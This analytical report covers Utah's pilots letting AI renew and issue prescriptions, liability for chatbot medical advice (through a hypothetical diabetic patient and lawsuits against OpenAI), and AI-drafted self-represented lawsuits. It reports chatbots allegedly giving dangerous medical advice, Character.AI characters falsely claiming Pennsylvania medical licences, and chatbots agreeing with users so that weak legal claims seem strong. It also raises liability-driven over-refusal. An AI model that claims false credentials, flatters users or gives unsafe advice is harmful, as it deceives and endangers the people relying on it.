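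One of the memorandum's arguments is weaker than it looks. It justifies the softer rule partly on the ground that the permitted list already excludes drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the list includes metformin for diabetes and levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, and the same memorandum names kidney and thyroid tests among the results a doctor would want to see. It goes on to propose new conditions for several drugs on the list:

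- For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, questions about bleeding before every refill, current laboratory results on file, and a doctor's visit at about 90 days.
- For long-term prednisone, a steroid, a visit at 60 days and every three months after that.
- For chlorthalidone, a diuretic, a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

It also proposed removing flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a barbiturate used in headache tablets, from the list. These changes bring the AI's service closer to what the board wanted, at least for the riskier drugs, by restoring the doctor's visit.

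The agreement does not provide for a direct comparison, which would send the same requests to Doctronic and to an ordinary clinic's refill queue, then count missed interactions, overdue tests and days without medicine. After three months, the Office said it had no robust evidence of benefits to patients yet, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that patients not taking their medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US, but he attributed only about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription. That share includes patients who cannot afford the drug, and faster renewal cannot help with its cost.

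### Insurance for the AI's mistakes

Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports that Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for its AI. The insured party must be the company, perhaps together with the doctors named on the prescriptions, because an AI system cannot own a policy or owe damages. Malpractice insurance normally pays the cost of defending a claim and any compensation the insured owes, so it would not pay a patient simply because a renewal had gone wrong.

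The state's FAQ does not name an insurer or give the policy's limit, price or exclusions, so it is unclear whether the cover is the same when a doctor has approved the renewal and when the AI has acted alone. That is the difference that matters most for the later phases. Under the FAQ, companies in the programme must either hold insurance that explicitly covers AI-related clinical risks or insure themselves. The agreement Doctronic signed in October 2025 does not include this requirement, so the state seems to have added it later. A company that insures itself pays claims from its own funds, so a patient harmed by a start-up that then fails might recover nothing.

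However, when the Office reviewed Doctronic's terms of service for its May memorandum, they stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied any doctor–patient relationship, and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the cap would nearly always have been $200, which is 0.4% of a $50,000 loss. If a court had upheld those terms, the insurer would have had almost nothing to pay. The Office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, and its later slides list changes to the terms among the improvements to the pilot. Companies in the programme may no longer broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

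Michelle Mello, the Stanford law professor who wrote the JAMA Health Forum commentary, said that courts have not worked out liability for medical AI, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". She also considers most of the permitted drugs low-risk, so the first serious claim may not come for some time.

### From renewals to first prescriptions

Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic was still in its first phase seven months after the launch, although the company had told the Associated Press in July that it expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The agreement's 12-month term ended in October 2026. According to the state's FAQ, any continuation is up to the Office, but the page does not announce a decision.

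In March, the commentary summarised by Stanford Law School criticised the pilot for having no plans for independent evaluation. The state has since begun an independent evaluation, but the agreement rates published so far come from Doctronic's own doctors. The American College of Physicians has urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows that they are safe and effective. The board now has a working group that reviews proposals with the Office, and outside evaluators will also vet new applicants.

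The programme has since grown. Legion Health, the second company to receive approval, renews psychiatric medicines for stable patients, mainly common treatments for anxiety and depression. Its limits are tighter than Doctronic's. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, it may not renew benzodiazepines or antipsychotics, and it must hand the patient over to a clinician at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. August AI, a health companion app, also has approval for routine refills, but its pilot had not begun by early October.

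Nolla Health's pilot goes further by letting AI issue initial prescriptions. Adults in Utah with mild or moderate acne send photographs and answer questions, and the system chooses from a fixed set of creams and gels. It may not prescribe pills or treat severe acne. The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Doctors approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the next 500 patients' prescriptions daily after the AI has issued them, and then check a weekly sample. The company says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations.

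Nolla's pilot is safer than the renewal pilot in one respect, because a wrong acne cream does less harm than a wrong dose of a blood thinner. But Nolla's AI has to make the diagnosis, whereas a renewal continues a prescription that a doctor already chose. Mello had warned that accepting one use of AI in medicine quickly leads to a much larger role for it than anyone intended. Utah went from renewals to first prescriptions in nine months, before it had published any results from renewals made without a doctor's prior approval. The Office has also asked the medical board to help it evaluate about 40 more proposals.

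## Who pays when AI medical advice causes harm

Utah now requires the companies in its programme to insure against their AI's clinical mistakes or to cover the cost themselves. Most people who ask a chatbot about their health have no such protection. A patient injured by a doctor can sue for malpractice, but it is unsettled whether someone injured by a chatbot's advice can recover anything. Malpractice law, however, compensates only a small fraction of the patients whom doctors injure.

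### What a patient has to prove

A malpractice claim has four elements:

- **Duty.** The doctor owed this patient professional care. The duty normally begins when the doctor agrees to treat or advise them.
- **Breach.** The doctor did something that a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would not have done. Some wrong diagnoses pass this test, because competent doctors also make them.
- **Causation.** Proper care would probably have prevented the harm.
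- **Damage.** The patient suffered a real loss, such as an injury, lost earnings or the cost of further treatment.

A claim fails if any of these is missing. The patient usually needs another doctor to testify about breach and causation, which makes even a strong case expensive.

Maria, an invented patient, is 24 and has type 1 diabetes. One evening she is vomiting, her blood sugar is high, and a home test shows ketones, the acids that build up when the body lacks insulin. She asks whether to go to hospital and is told to see a doctor the next day. She has diabetic ketoacidosis, and by morning she is barely conscious. She leaves intensive care with permanent kidney damage and losses of $500,000. ChatGPT Health occasionally gave similar advice in the Mount Sinai test. Maria's chance of compensation depends heavily on whether a person or an AI told her to wait.

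### A doctor, with and without AI

If Maria had phoned her own doctor, the duty would be clear and the breach fairly clear, since the doctors who designed that test regard even mild ketoacidosis as an emergency. If she had not mentioned the ketones, the claim would depend on whether a competent doctor would have asked. Malpractice law therefore treats asking for relevant information as part of the doctor's job.

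Causation is harder to prove, because the doctor's lawyers may argue that her kidneys were already failing when she called. In many US states, she would have to show a better than even chance that prompt treatment would have saved them. Pennsylvania has a more lenient standard, which lets a jury consider the case if the negligence increased the risk of harm. Law360's *Pa. Supreme Court OKs Cancer Misdiagnosis Retrial* reports that the state's highest court reinforced that standard when it allowed a new trial over a patient's cancer treatment.

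If Maria wins, the doctor's insurer pays, up to the policy limit. A hospital that employs the doctor is usually liable too. Law360's *Pa. Justices Urged To Toss $207M UPenn Med Mal Verdict* reports that the US Chamber of Commerce objects to a record award on the ground that the jury found no individual hospital employee negligent. That verdict is an outlier and under appeal, but it shows how far an institution's liability may extend.

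Suppose the doctor typed Maria's symptoms into an AI tool and passed on its recommendation to wait. Her claim against the doctor hardly changes. The court would still ask what a competent doctor would have done, and the tool's advice is not a defence in itself. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, note that doctors are liable only when they depart from the accepted standard and harm follows. The safest legal course for a doctor is therefore to use AI to confirm ordinary practice, even when the AI's unusual suggestion is better.

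That could change as AI becomes routine, because the standard of care follows what competent doctors do. A doctor might then breach that standard by ignoring a correct warning. Clinicians at Penda Health often failed to act fully on correct alerts, and in a lawsuit the record of such an alert would be damaging evidence.

Maria could also sue the hospital for choosing a poor tool, or the company that sold it. The company would probably reply that it supplied the tool to a trained professional who was supposed to check the output. Its contract with the hospital may determine which of them finally bears the cost. Whatever the contract says, Maria has at least one defendant who clearly owed her a duty and probably has insurance.

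### Suing the company behind a chatbot

If Maria asked a consumer chatbot, she would have trouble bringing a malpractice claim, because the company is not a licensed professional and never accepted her as a patient. She could instead try suing for ordinary negligence or under product liability or consumer protection law.

In a negligence claim, she would argue that the company failed to take reasonable care in designing, testing or releasing the chatbot. The company might deny that it owed her any duty over what the chatbot wrote. US courts have been reluctant to impose such a duty on publishers. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on an encyclopaedia ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. A chatbot differs importantly from an encyclopaedia because the company's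 own model composes a reply to one person's symptoms.

OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what a gunman at Florida State University planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument would be weaker against Maria, because she told the chatbot about the danger and was harmed by following its reply, not by a third person's crime.

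Under strict product liability, she would not have to prove carelessness, because a manufacturer pays for injuries caused by a defective product even if it took care. But the rule developed for physical goods, and the court in the mushroom case refused to apply it to ideas in a book. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida ruled in 2025 that product claims could proceed if they concerned the design of the chatbot app rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed the distinction.

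Maria's lawyers would therefore need to identify a design fault that caused the wrong answer. They might argue that the company should have made its chatbot recommend emergency care whenever a diabetic user reports vomiting and ketones. Comparisons with other products could help show that a safer design was possible. ChatGPT Health usually got the asthma case wrong, for example, while six general-purpose models got it right. Ketoacidosis would be a harder case for her, because ChatGPT Health usually gave the right advice about it and the company could argue that no design eliminates every error.

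Consumer protection law covers false or misleading claims about safety. It is a poor way to get compensation in California, where a private plaintiff suing under the Unfair Competition Law can seek an injunction or the return of money but not damages for an injury. Someone who used a free chatbot has little money to get back. The law is more useful to state attorneys general, who can seek penalties and changes to the product.

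The company will also rely on its terms of use, which can include a warning not to treat the output as medical advice and a waiver or cap on what users can recover. Courts are often sceptical of waivers for physical injury. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), California's Supreme Court refused to enforce a hospital's waiver of liability for negligence, partly because a patient who needs treatment is in no position to bargain. A chatbot company could reply that nobody needs its product the way a patient needs a hospital. UK law is firmer and prevents a business from excluding liability to consumers for death or injury caused by its negligence. Even where a waiver fails, a warning may help the company because it affects whether Maria's reliance on the output was reasonable.

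Proving causation may be the largest obstacle. The transcript is better evidence than most patients have of a telephone call, but it shows only what the chatbot told the patient. She must also show that she would have gone to hospital that night without the chatbot's advice. If she would have gone to bed anyway, the advice did not make her worse off. If the chatbot told her to go to the emergency room if her ketones rose, and she missed that instruction, a jury might reduce her award or reject the claim.

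### The suits over health advice

Several patients and families are testing these theories in lawsuits against OpenAI. The best-documented case is Tech Justice Law's *Winters v. OpenAI* (2026), filed in San Francisco in July for Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that regulate functions such as blood pressure. The chatbot allegedly advised him to stay in a recliner and avoid moving much, and told him his dizzy spells would become serious only after eight to ten more episodes.

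On July 13, 2025, blood clots in both lungs nearly killed a ChatGPT user. Hours earlier, according to a legal complaint, the chatbot had described tenderness in his groin as "not something dangerous". His doctors thought immobility had probably caused the clots.

If the allegations are true, Winters has a stronger case on causation than Maria would. The chatbot told him to do what his doctors blamed, whereas Maria's chatbot only failed to send her to hospital. The complaint also describes a pattern over several months, in which the chatbot recommended seeing a doctor less often as the conversations grew longer. That is easier to present as a design fault than one wrong answer. But the complaint contains facts that OpenAI could use. Winters's relatives had urged him to seek care, and ChatGPT carried a label warning that it could make mistakes. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed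 a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* gives the company's position that the chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals.

Three other suits make related allegations:

- Samuel Nelson, a college student, died of an overdose after ChatGPT allegedly recommended combining Xanax with kratom, a herbal drug. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that the conversations took place on a version it has since withdrawn.
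- The parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy sued in October 2026. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A doctor had prescribed the medicine, as Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, notes.
- CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT broke California law when it advised a man on treatment for his mental health.

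Withdrawing an old model does not excuse harm it has already done, but it weakens the case for an order to change the product. It may also mean that these cases do not represent current chatbots. Lawsuits also cannot show how often such harm happens, since people who received good advice have no reason to sue.

California is handling many of the suits against OpenAI together. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of 12 cases, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The order, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), covers suits from Los Angeles and San Francisco. Many of the coordinated claims concern self-harm or delusions, but a ruling on whether OpenAI owed a duty of care, or whether ChatGPT is a product, would also affect the medical cases. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths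 Take Their Fight* reported that the families were still waiting to learn whether the company is legally responsible.

State governments have also sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate suits that eight state attorneys general filed on October 14, after Florida sued in June. In the October suits, the attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, and they list dangerous medical advice among the harms. These cases could change how the company designs and markets ChatGPT, but a victory for a state would not necessarily compensate an injured user.

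### Chatbots that claim to hold a licence

Some chatbots claim to be doctors. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026) concerns Character.AI, a site where users create and talk to fictional characters. A state investigator opened a free account and chose "Emilie", whose profile read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired. The character suggested he might be depressed, offered an assessment, and said it had a Pennsylvania licence, giving a licence number that was not valid.

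The state filed the suit in May 2026, asking a court to stop what it calls the unlawful practice of medicine. The Pennsylvania statute doesn't require proof that anyone was hurt, so the state can act before a patient comes to harm. But an injunction would not compensate anyone already injured, and it would bind only the company in the case. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that characters on five other sites, including Replika and Talkie, gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when a journalist prompted them a month after the suit was filed.

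Since January 1, 2026, section 4999.9 of California's Business and Professions Code has applied the state's restrictions on professional titles to companies that develop or deploy AI. These companies may not use terms that imply a licensed human is providing the care or advice, either in an AI system's advertising or in its functions. The statute provides for administrative enforcement.

Winters's lawyers are trying to use that statute to win damages. They rely on negligence per se, a rule under which breaking a safety law can create a presumption of carelessness that the defendant must rebut. The obvious problem is timing, because his embolism happened almost six months before section 4999.9 took effect. They also cite California's older ban on practising medicine without a licence, which avoids the timing problem but requires the court to accept that OpenAI was practising medicine. An insurer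 has made a similar accusation about legal advice, according to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*.

Even if a court accepts the accusation, the lack of a licence does not by itself show what caused an injury. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court held that a patient paralysed after treatment by an unlicensed chiropractor still had to prove that the treatment was unskilful. The state's legislature later changed the law so that unlicensed practice counts as evidence of negligence. The court's reasoning is still relevant to AI, because a licence would not have changed the advice Maria read.

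New York's Senate Bill S7263 would give users a more direct remedy by letting them sue a chatbot's operator for actual losses caused by advice that would amount to unlicensed practice if a person gave it. The operator could not avoid liability just by telling users that they were talking to a machine. Maria's chatbot never claimed to be a doctor, so the Pennsylvania and California rules on false credentials would do little for her, but this bill might help her. It could also discourage companies from letting their chatbots answer medical questions, including ones the chatbots answer well.

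### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, which settles a question American courts are still debating. The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. Earlier products remain under the 1985 rules, so a European counterpart of Winters could not use the new directive for an injury in 2025.

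The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. A manufacturer cannot exclude this liability by contract. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

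This would help Maria a lot, because she could hardly work out from her own conversation why the model answered as it did. But under the directive's recitals, which explain how to read it, information is not a product. A newspaper column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader was injured. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021, under the old rules, that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company might argue that its reply was information too. Courts have yet to decide, but the better view seems to be that a system that generates advice is functioning as software, and that harmful replies can be evidence of a defect in it.

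The directive does not replace negligence law, which still varies between member states. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

### A vendor that accepts a doctor's liability

A company could avoid much of this uncertainty by accepting liability for its AI's advice as a doctor would. Doctronic's insurance in Utah is an early step toward this. In the fullest version, the company would promise patients that its advice will meet the standard of a reasonably competent doctor, and would insure that promise.

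Maria would then not need to argue about duty or whether software is a product. As in an ordinary malpractice case, an expert could testify that a competent doctor would have sent her to hospital. She would still have to prove causation and damage. If the company had promised only to reimburse a clinic, the agreement would protect the clinic and might give Maria no claim of her own.

| Who advised Maria | Duty to her | Likely source of payment | Main difficulty |
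|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | Clear | Malpractice insurer or hospital | Causation |
| Doctor relying on AI | Clear for the doctor | The same, perhaps with a share from the vendor | Causation, and dividing the cost |
| Consumer chatbot | Disputed | The company, if a court finds it liable | Duty, product status and causation |
| AI with a doctor's liability | Accepted by contract | The vendor or its insurer | Causation, policy limits and exclusions |

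Insuring an AI also carries a greater risk of many claims at once than insuring a doctor. A doctor's bad habit affects that doctor's patients, but a fault in a widely used model can produce the same error in many places. If 50 people suffered losses like Maria's, their claims would total $25 million. A policy with a $5 million limit would cover a fifth of that, and a small company might have no money to pay the rest. A regulator that requires insurance should therefore check the policy's total limit as well as its limit per claim.

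### How many injured patients receive compensation

The evidence suggests that most patients of human doctors are not well protected either. *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio et al., 1991) linked the records of about 30,000 patients treated in New York hospitals in 1984 to malpractice claims. Reviewers judged that negligence had injured 280 of them. Only eight of the 280 filed a claim, or about 1.5% after weighting the sample to represent the state.

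Patients who do claim often succeed. In *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, Studdert and colleagues (2006) had doctors review 1,452 closed claims from five US insurers. Patients received payment in 73% of the claims where an error had caused an injury and in 28% of those where the reviewers found an injury but no error. Courts and insurers therefore distinguished good claims from bad ones fairly well, but far from perfectly. Claims took an average of five years from injury to resolution, and for every dollar of compensation, another 54 cents went to lawyers, experts and other administrative costs.

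Together, the two studies imply that roughly 1% of negligently injured patients were paid. Localio's estimate of 7.6 negligent injuries in the state for every claim of any kind allows a more generous calculation. If every claim had concerned a negligent injury, and just over half had led to payment as in the later study, the share would be about 7%. These figures are old and American, and they include minor injuries not worth suing over. Someone with Maria's losses is much more likely to find a lawyer. Still, many patients never learn that negligence caused their injury, which is the usual problem with a credence good.

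### What the right to sue is worth

These figures change the earlier calculation of what advice is worth, which assumed that a professional's client would recover half of any loss. With a possible loss of 50,000, the professional's advice was then worth 150. If clients recover only 7% on average because so few are compensated, its value falls to about −500. At 1% it is close to −600, the value with no liability. Giving the chatbot's users the same 7% would raise its value only from −3,600 to −3,250.

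The right to sue could be worth more if it prevents mistakes. In the same example, reducing the chance of harmful advice by one percentage point is worth 500 to the client, while a 7% recovery rate is worth about 105. So the case for liability depends largely on whether it makes doctors more careful.

The evidence that liability improves care is weak. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies and found that most showed no significant link between a higher risk of liability and better care. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) compared active-duty members of the armed forces, who could not sue over treatment at military hospitals, with other patients there, who could. It found that immunity from suits reduced spending on inpatient care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. However, *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*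 (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that preventable injuries in hospitals became more common after states capped malpractice damages.

None of this shows that an adviser with no liability would be equally careful. The military doctors could still lose their licences, and they treated patients who could sue. A chatbot company doesn't face either pressure in the same form. Liability might also work better on a company than on doctors, because the company can correct one model for all its users, while each doctor has to change their own habits. The company also has records of what it told users.

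Liability can also make a company too cautious. Doctors who fear lawsuits sometimes order unnecessary tests, and a chatbot company could send every worried user to the emergency room or refuse to answer. In his complaint, Winters asks the court to order the company to block questions about diagnosis and treatment in a way users cannot get around. That might have protected him, but it would also take away advice from people who have no doctor to ask. A court could instead hold the company responsible for failing to recognise emergencies that competing systems recognise, so it could still answer routine questions.

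New Zealand's public accident scheme pays for injuries caused by treatment without requiring proof of negligence. In exchange, patients generally give up the right to sue for compensation. They must still show that treatment caused the injury. The scheme would not help Maria if she had asked a chatbot, because its cover for treatment injuries depends on care from a registered health professional.

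## Lawsuits written with AI by people without lawyers

People without lawyers also use chatbots to bring lawsuits. Courts record who filed each case and how it ended, so researchers can study outcomes more easily than they can with medical advice. US records suggest that AI has made lawsuits much easier to start, but so far they don't show that it has made them easier to win.

### The rise in self-represented plaintiffs

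In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) studied more than 4.5 million civil cases in the US federal courts from fiscal years 2005 to 2026, excluding those brought by prisoners. For almost two decades, about 11% of cases involved a self-represented ("pro se") litigant, a person who goes to court without a lawyer. The share rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of such cases grew from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490.

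The growth came almost entirely from plaintiffs, the people who bring a case. Cases in which only the plaintiff lacked a lawyer roughly doubled, from 19,705 a year to 39,167, while those in which only the defendant lacked one fell from 4,650 to 3,896. Most of the growth was in types of case that people had often brought without a lawyer, such as civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination claims. In types where self-representation was rare, such as patent and product liability cases, the share of self-represented cases barely changed.

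Shah and Levy also looked for AI writing directly. They randomly selected 200 complaints (the documents that start a case) from each year from 2019 to 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector.

| Year filed | Complaints flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | 1 of 800 | 0.1% |
| 2023 | 2 of 200 | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 7 of 200 | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 21 of 200 | 10.5% |
| Early 2026 | 36 of 200 | 18.0% |

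The detector flagged only one complaint from before 2023, probably by mistake, so false alarms seem to be rare. With only 200 complaints a year, the true figure for 2026 could plausibly be between 13% and 24%. An earlier evaluation found that Pangram missed between 0.5% and 3.8% of AI-written texts, but Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that it included no legal documents. Detectors also miss much paraphrased AI text, so some AI-written complaints may well have gone undetected.

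The 18% comes from a sample that included complaints written by lawyers. It is sometimes mistaken for the share of self-represented litigants who use AI, as in Georgetown Law's response. The sample also probably had too few complaints from people without lawyers, because lawyers, journalists and researchers upload most of the documents in the archive it came from. The share among self-represented litigants could therefore be much higher.

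State courts, which handle most US cases, may see more AI writing than federal courts. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports on a Stanford University study of Santa Clara and San Francisco counties in California. More than a third of the civil lawsuits filed there in 2026, excluding debt collection cases, showed signs of AI writing.

### Other explanations for the rise

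Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused the increase, because everyone gained access to chatbots at about the same time, which left no unaffected courts for comparison. Georgetown Law suggests two other causes. Household debt has grown, and in 2025 the federal government pulled back from suing companies on behalf of consumers and victims of discrimination.

The debt explanation fits the records poorly. People who fall behind on their debts mostly become defendants, and the number of self-represented defendants fell. Georgetown Law also cites a rise in self-representation from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012, after the financial crisis, but the courts' annual totals show no rise of that size. According to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026), the share in 89 federal districts stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% every year from 2005 to 2022.

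The retreat of federal enforcement is more plausible as a partial cause, since it would push people to bring their own cases, and the number of cases rose more in 2025 than in any other year. But it cannot explain why the share had already reached 14.5% in the fiscal year ending in September 2024.

If AI did contribute, some of the new plaintiffs may be people who would otherwise have hired a lawyer. In Shah and Levy's simple model, a person hires a lawyer if the lawyer's value to them, V, is at least the price, p. V is the improvement in the expected result plus the effort the lawyer saves. AI reduces V by a, because it makes a person's own legal work easier and perhaps better. People whose V was between p and p + a before AI then stop hiring lawyers. Others, who would not have sued, now find it worthwhile to sue alone.

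The second group seems to be larger. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compared federal filings before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Self-represented plaintiffs filed about 2,270 more cases per quarter, while represented plaintiffs filed about 1,020 fewer. Even if all of those 1,020 cases were instead filed without a lawyer, they would account for less than half of the increase in self-represented filings.

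### How the cases ended

Shah and Levy compared the outcomes of self-represented cases that ended within 180 days of filing. The fixed period matters because many recent cases are still open and only the quick ones have finished.

| Outcome within 180 days | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | about 60% | 63% |
| Settlement | about 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented party lost | 19% | 13% |
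| Self-represented party won | under 1% | under 1% |

Georgetown Law points to the fall in losses and the rise in settlements as possible signs of improvement. But a dismissal usually leaves the plaintiff with nothing too, so the two should be counted together, and their combined share fell only from about 79% to 76%, a small improvement at best. Levy told MLex that it is still "very, very, very rare" for a self-represented litigant to win (*AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*).

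Some people may have benefited even though the percentages stayed stable. Settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, and dismissals rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. The records do not include the value of the settlements, and some defendants pay a little to avoid a larger legal bill.

Cohen-Sasson checked whether complaints with AI text did better or worse than others, which Shah and Levy did not do. The study used civil rights cases and a broad category of claims under other federal statutes. It flagged a complaint as likely AI writing if the complaint had a high combined score on three signs: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. The main comparison covered complaints that people had written freely instead of on a court form.

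The flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words against 4.4 in the others. Judges nevertheless dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the rest. Among cases that reached a clear judgment, plaintiffs won 6.4% of the flagged ones and 8.4% of the others. That is about three wins in 47 cases against 28 in 333, which is too few to show a difference either way. (These rates are higher than Shah and Levy's because they leave out cases that ended without a judgment.)

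The dismissal rate may be higher because AI leads people to file weaker cases, which they would not have spent weeks writing up themselves. About 79% of the flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70% of the others. These newcomers may have had weaker claims or known less about what to do after filing.

The delay before judgment could also produce part of the gap. AI writing became more common throughout the period, so the flagged cases are newer on average and have had less time to finish. Early dismissals will be overrepresented among those that have finished. Shah and Levy avoided this problem by using a fixed period, and they found almost no change in outcomes. But their method leaves out slow cases, which are the most likely to reach a trial.

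Detection errors are a less likely explanation, because randomly mislabeling some human-written complaints as AI-written, and vice versa, would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

Neither study measured whether complaints had become clearer. According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), AI can make an otherwise incoherent filing readable, which seems likely. But this may not help much in federal court, where judges must already read complaints from self-represented plaintiffs generously and often overlook technical defects. A complaint still needs facts that make a legal claim plausible, and a chatbot cannot supply those unless the plaintiff has them and mentions them.

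### What a lawyer does besides drafting

Daniel, a hypothetical plaintiff, is 58 and lost his warehouse job soon after he injured his back. He asks a chatbot to write a complaint accusing the company of age and disability discrimination, and it writes a good one.

A lawyer would first have asked whether Daniel had complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles such disputes. He normally has to do so before he can sue under these federal laws, and the deadline is 180 or 300 days, depending on the state. If he missed it, good drafting will not save the claims. A lawyer would also have decided which claims to bring. If the company replaced Daniel with a 60-year-old, the age claim is probably weak and may distract from the stronger one.

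Once the case starts, Daniel has to deliver the complaint to the company correctly and on time, answer its motions, and get evidence. The most important evidence may be in his supervisor's emails. He has the same right as a lawyer to demand them and to question the supervisor under oath, but he has to know how. He also has to negotiate with the company's lawyers, who may offer less if they doubt he can take the case to trial. At a hearing, he has to answer the judge's questions himself.

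A chatbot can help with some of this by explaining a motion or listing questions for the supervisor. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that knowledge of procedure is a separate barrier from legal reasoning, and that AI's high scores on reasoning tests lead people to expect too much of it. For instance, Daniel could ask about a deadline only if he suspected there was one. The Oxford trial found the same elicitation problem with patients.

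A lawyer may also tell Daniel not to sue, or to accept an offer and stop. Many American lawyers who represent individuals take a share of the award and nothing if they lose, so they turn down weak cases in their own interest. Chatbots have no such reason to refuse, and they tend to agree with their users. Cohen-Sasson suggests this may make a weak claim look stronger to the person bringing it. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* mentions an insurer's allegation that ChatGPT convinced a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a settled dispute.

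However, lawyers sometimes refuse good claims as well as bad ones. A lawyer working for a third of the award cannot afford to pursue a $3,000 claim, even a good one, and the person they turn away may wrongly conclude that the claim was bad.

### Randomised trials of legal representation

Lawyers choose their cases, so their clients would win more often than people without lawyers even if the lawyers made no difference. A few researchers have dealt with this by assigning legal help at random.

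*The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants in New York City's Housing Court* (Seron et al., 2001) reports the best-known randomized trial, in which 268 low-income tenants facing eviction were either offered legal help or left to manage alone. Courts entered final judgments against 22% of the tenants who had a lawyer and 51% of those who did not. Some tenants who were offered help never received a lawyer, so the difference between the two groups as assigned was smaller, though still large.

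James Greiner of Harvard Law School and his colleagues have since run several trials, with mixed results. *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (2013), the most relevant to AI, covers 129 eviction cases in a Massachusetts district court. All the tenants could get help filling in their court papers, and a random half were also offered full representation by a legal aid lawyer. About two-thirds of the tenants with that offer kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the others. They also gained more financially, the equivalent of 9.4 months' rent compared with 1.9 for the others.

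Help with court papers is roughly what a chatbot provides, so this trial suggests that drafting was much less than half of what those tenants needed. But *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (2012), a companion trial in a Massachusetts housing court, found that full representation made no significant difference. The comparison group could use a "lawyer for the day", who helped tenants negotiate or speak to the judge at the courthouse. A few hours of a lawyer's time at the right moment may provide much of the benefit of full representation, although differences between the two courts could also explain the result.

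In *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, Greiner and Pattanayak (2012) found that lawyers helped little in appeals over unemployment benefits. Claimants offered help by a Harvard student clinic won 76% of the time, and the others won 72%, a difference that could be due to chance. The offer also delayed the decision. Many claimants who weren't offered the clinic's help found help elsewhere, which makes the trial a weaker test of having no representative at all. The judges in these hearings also question claimants themselves, which leaves less for a lawyer to do.

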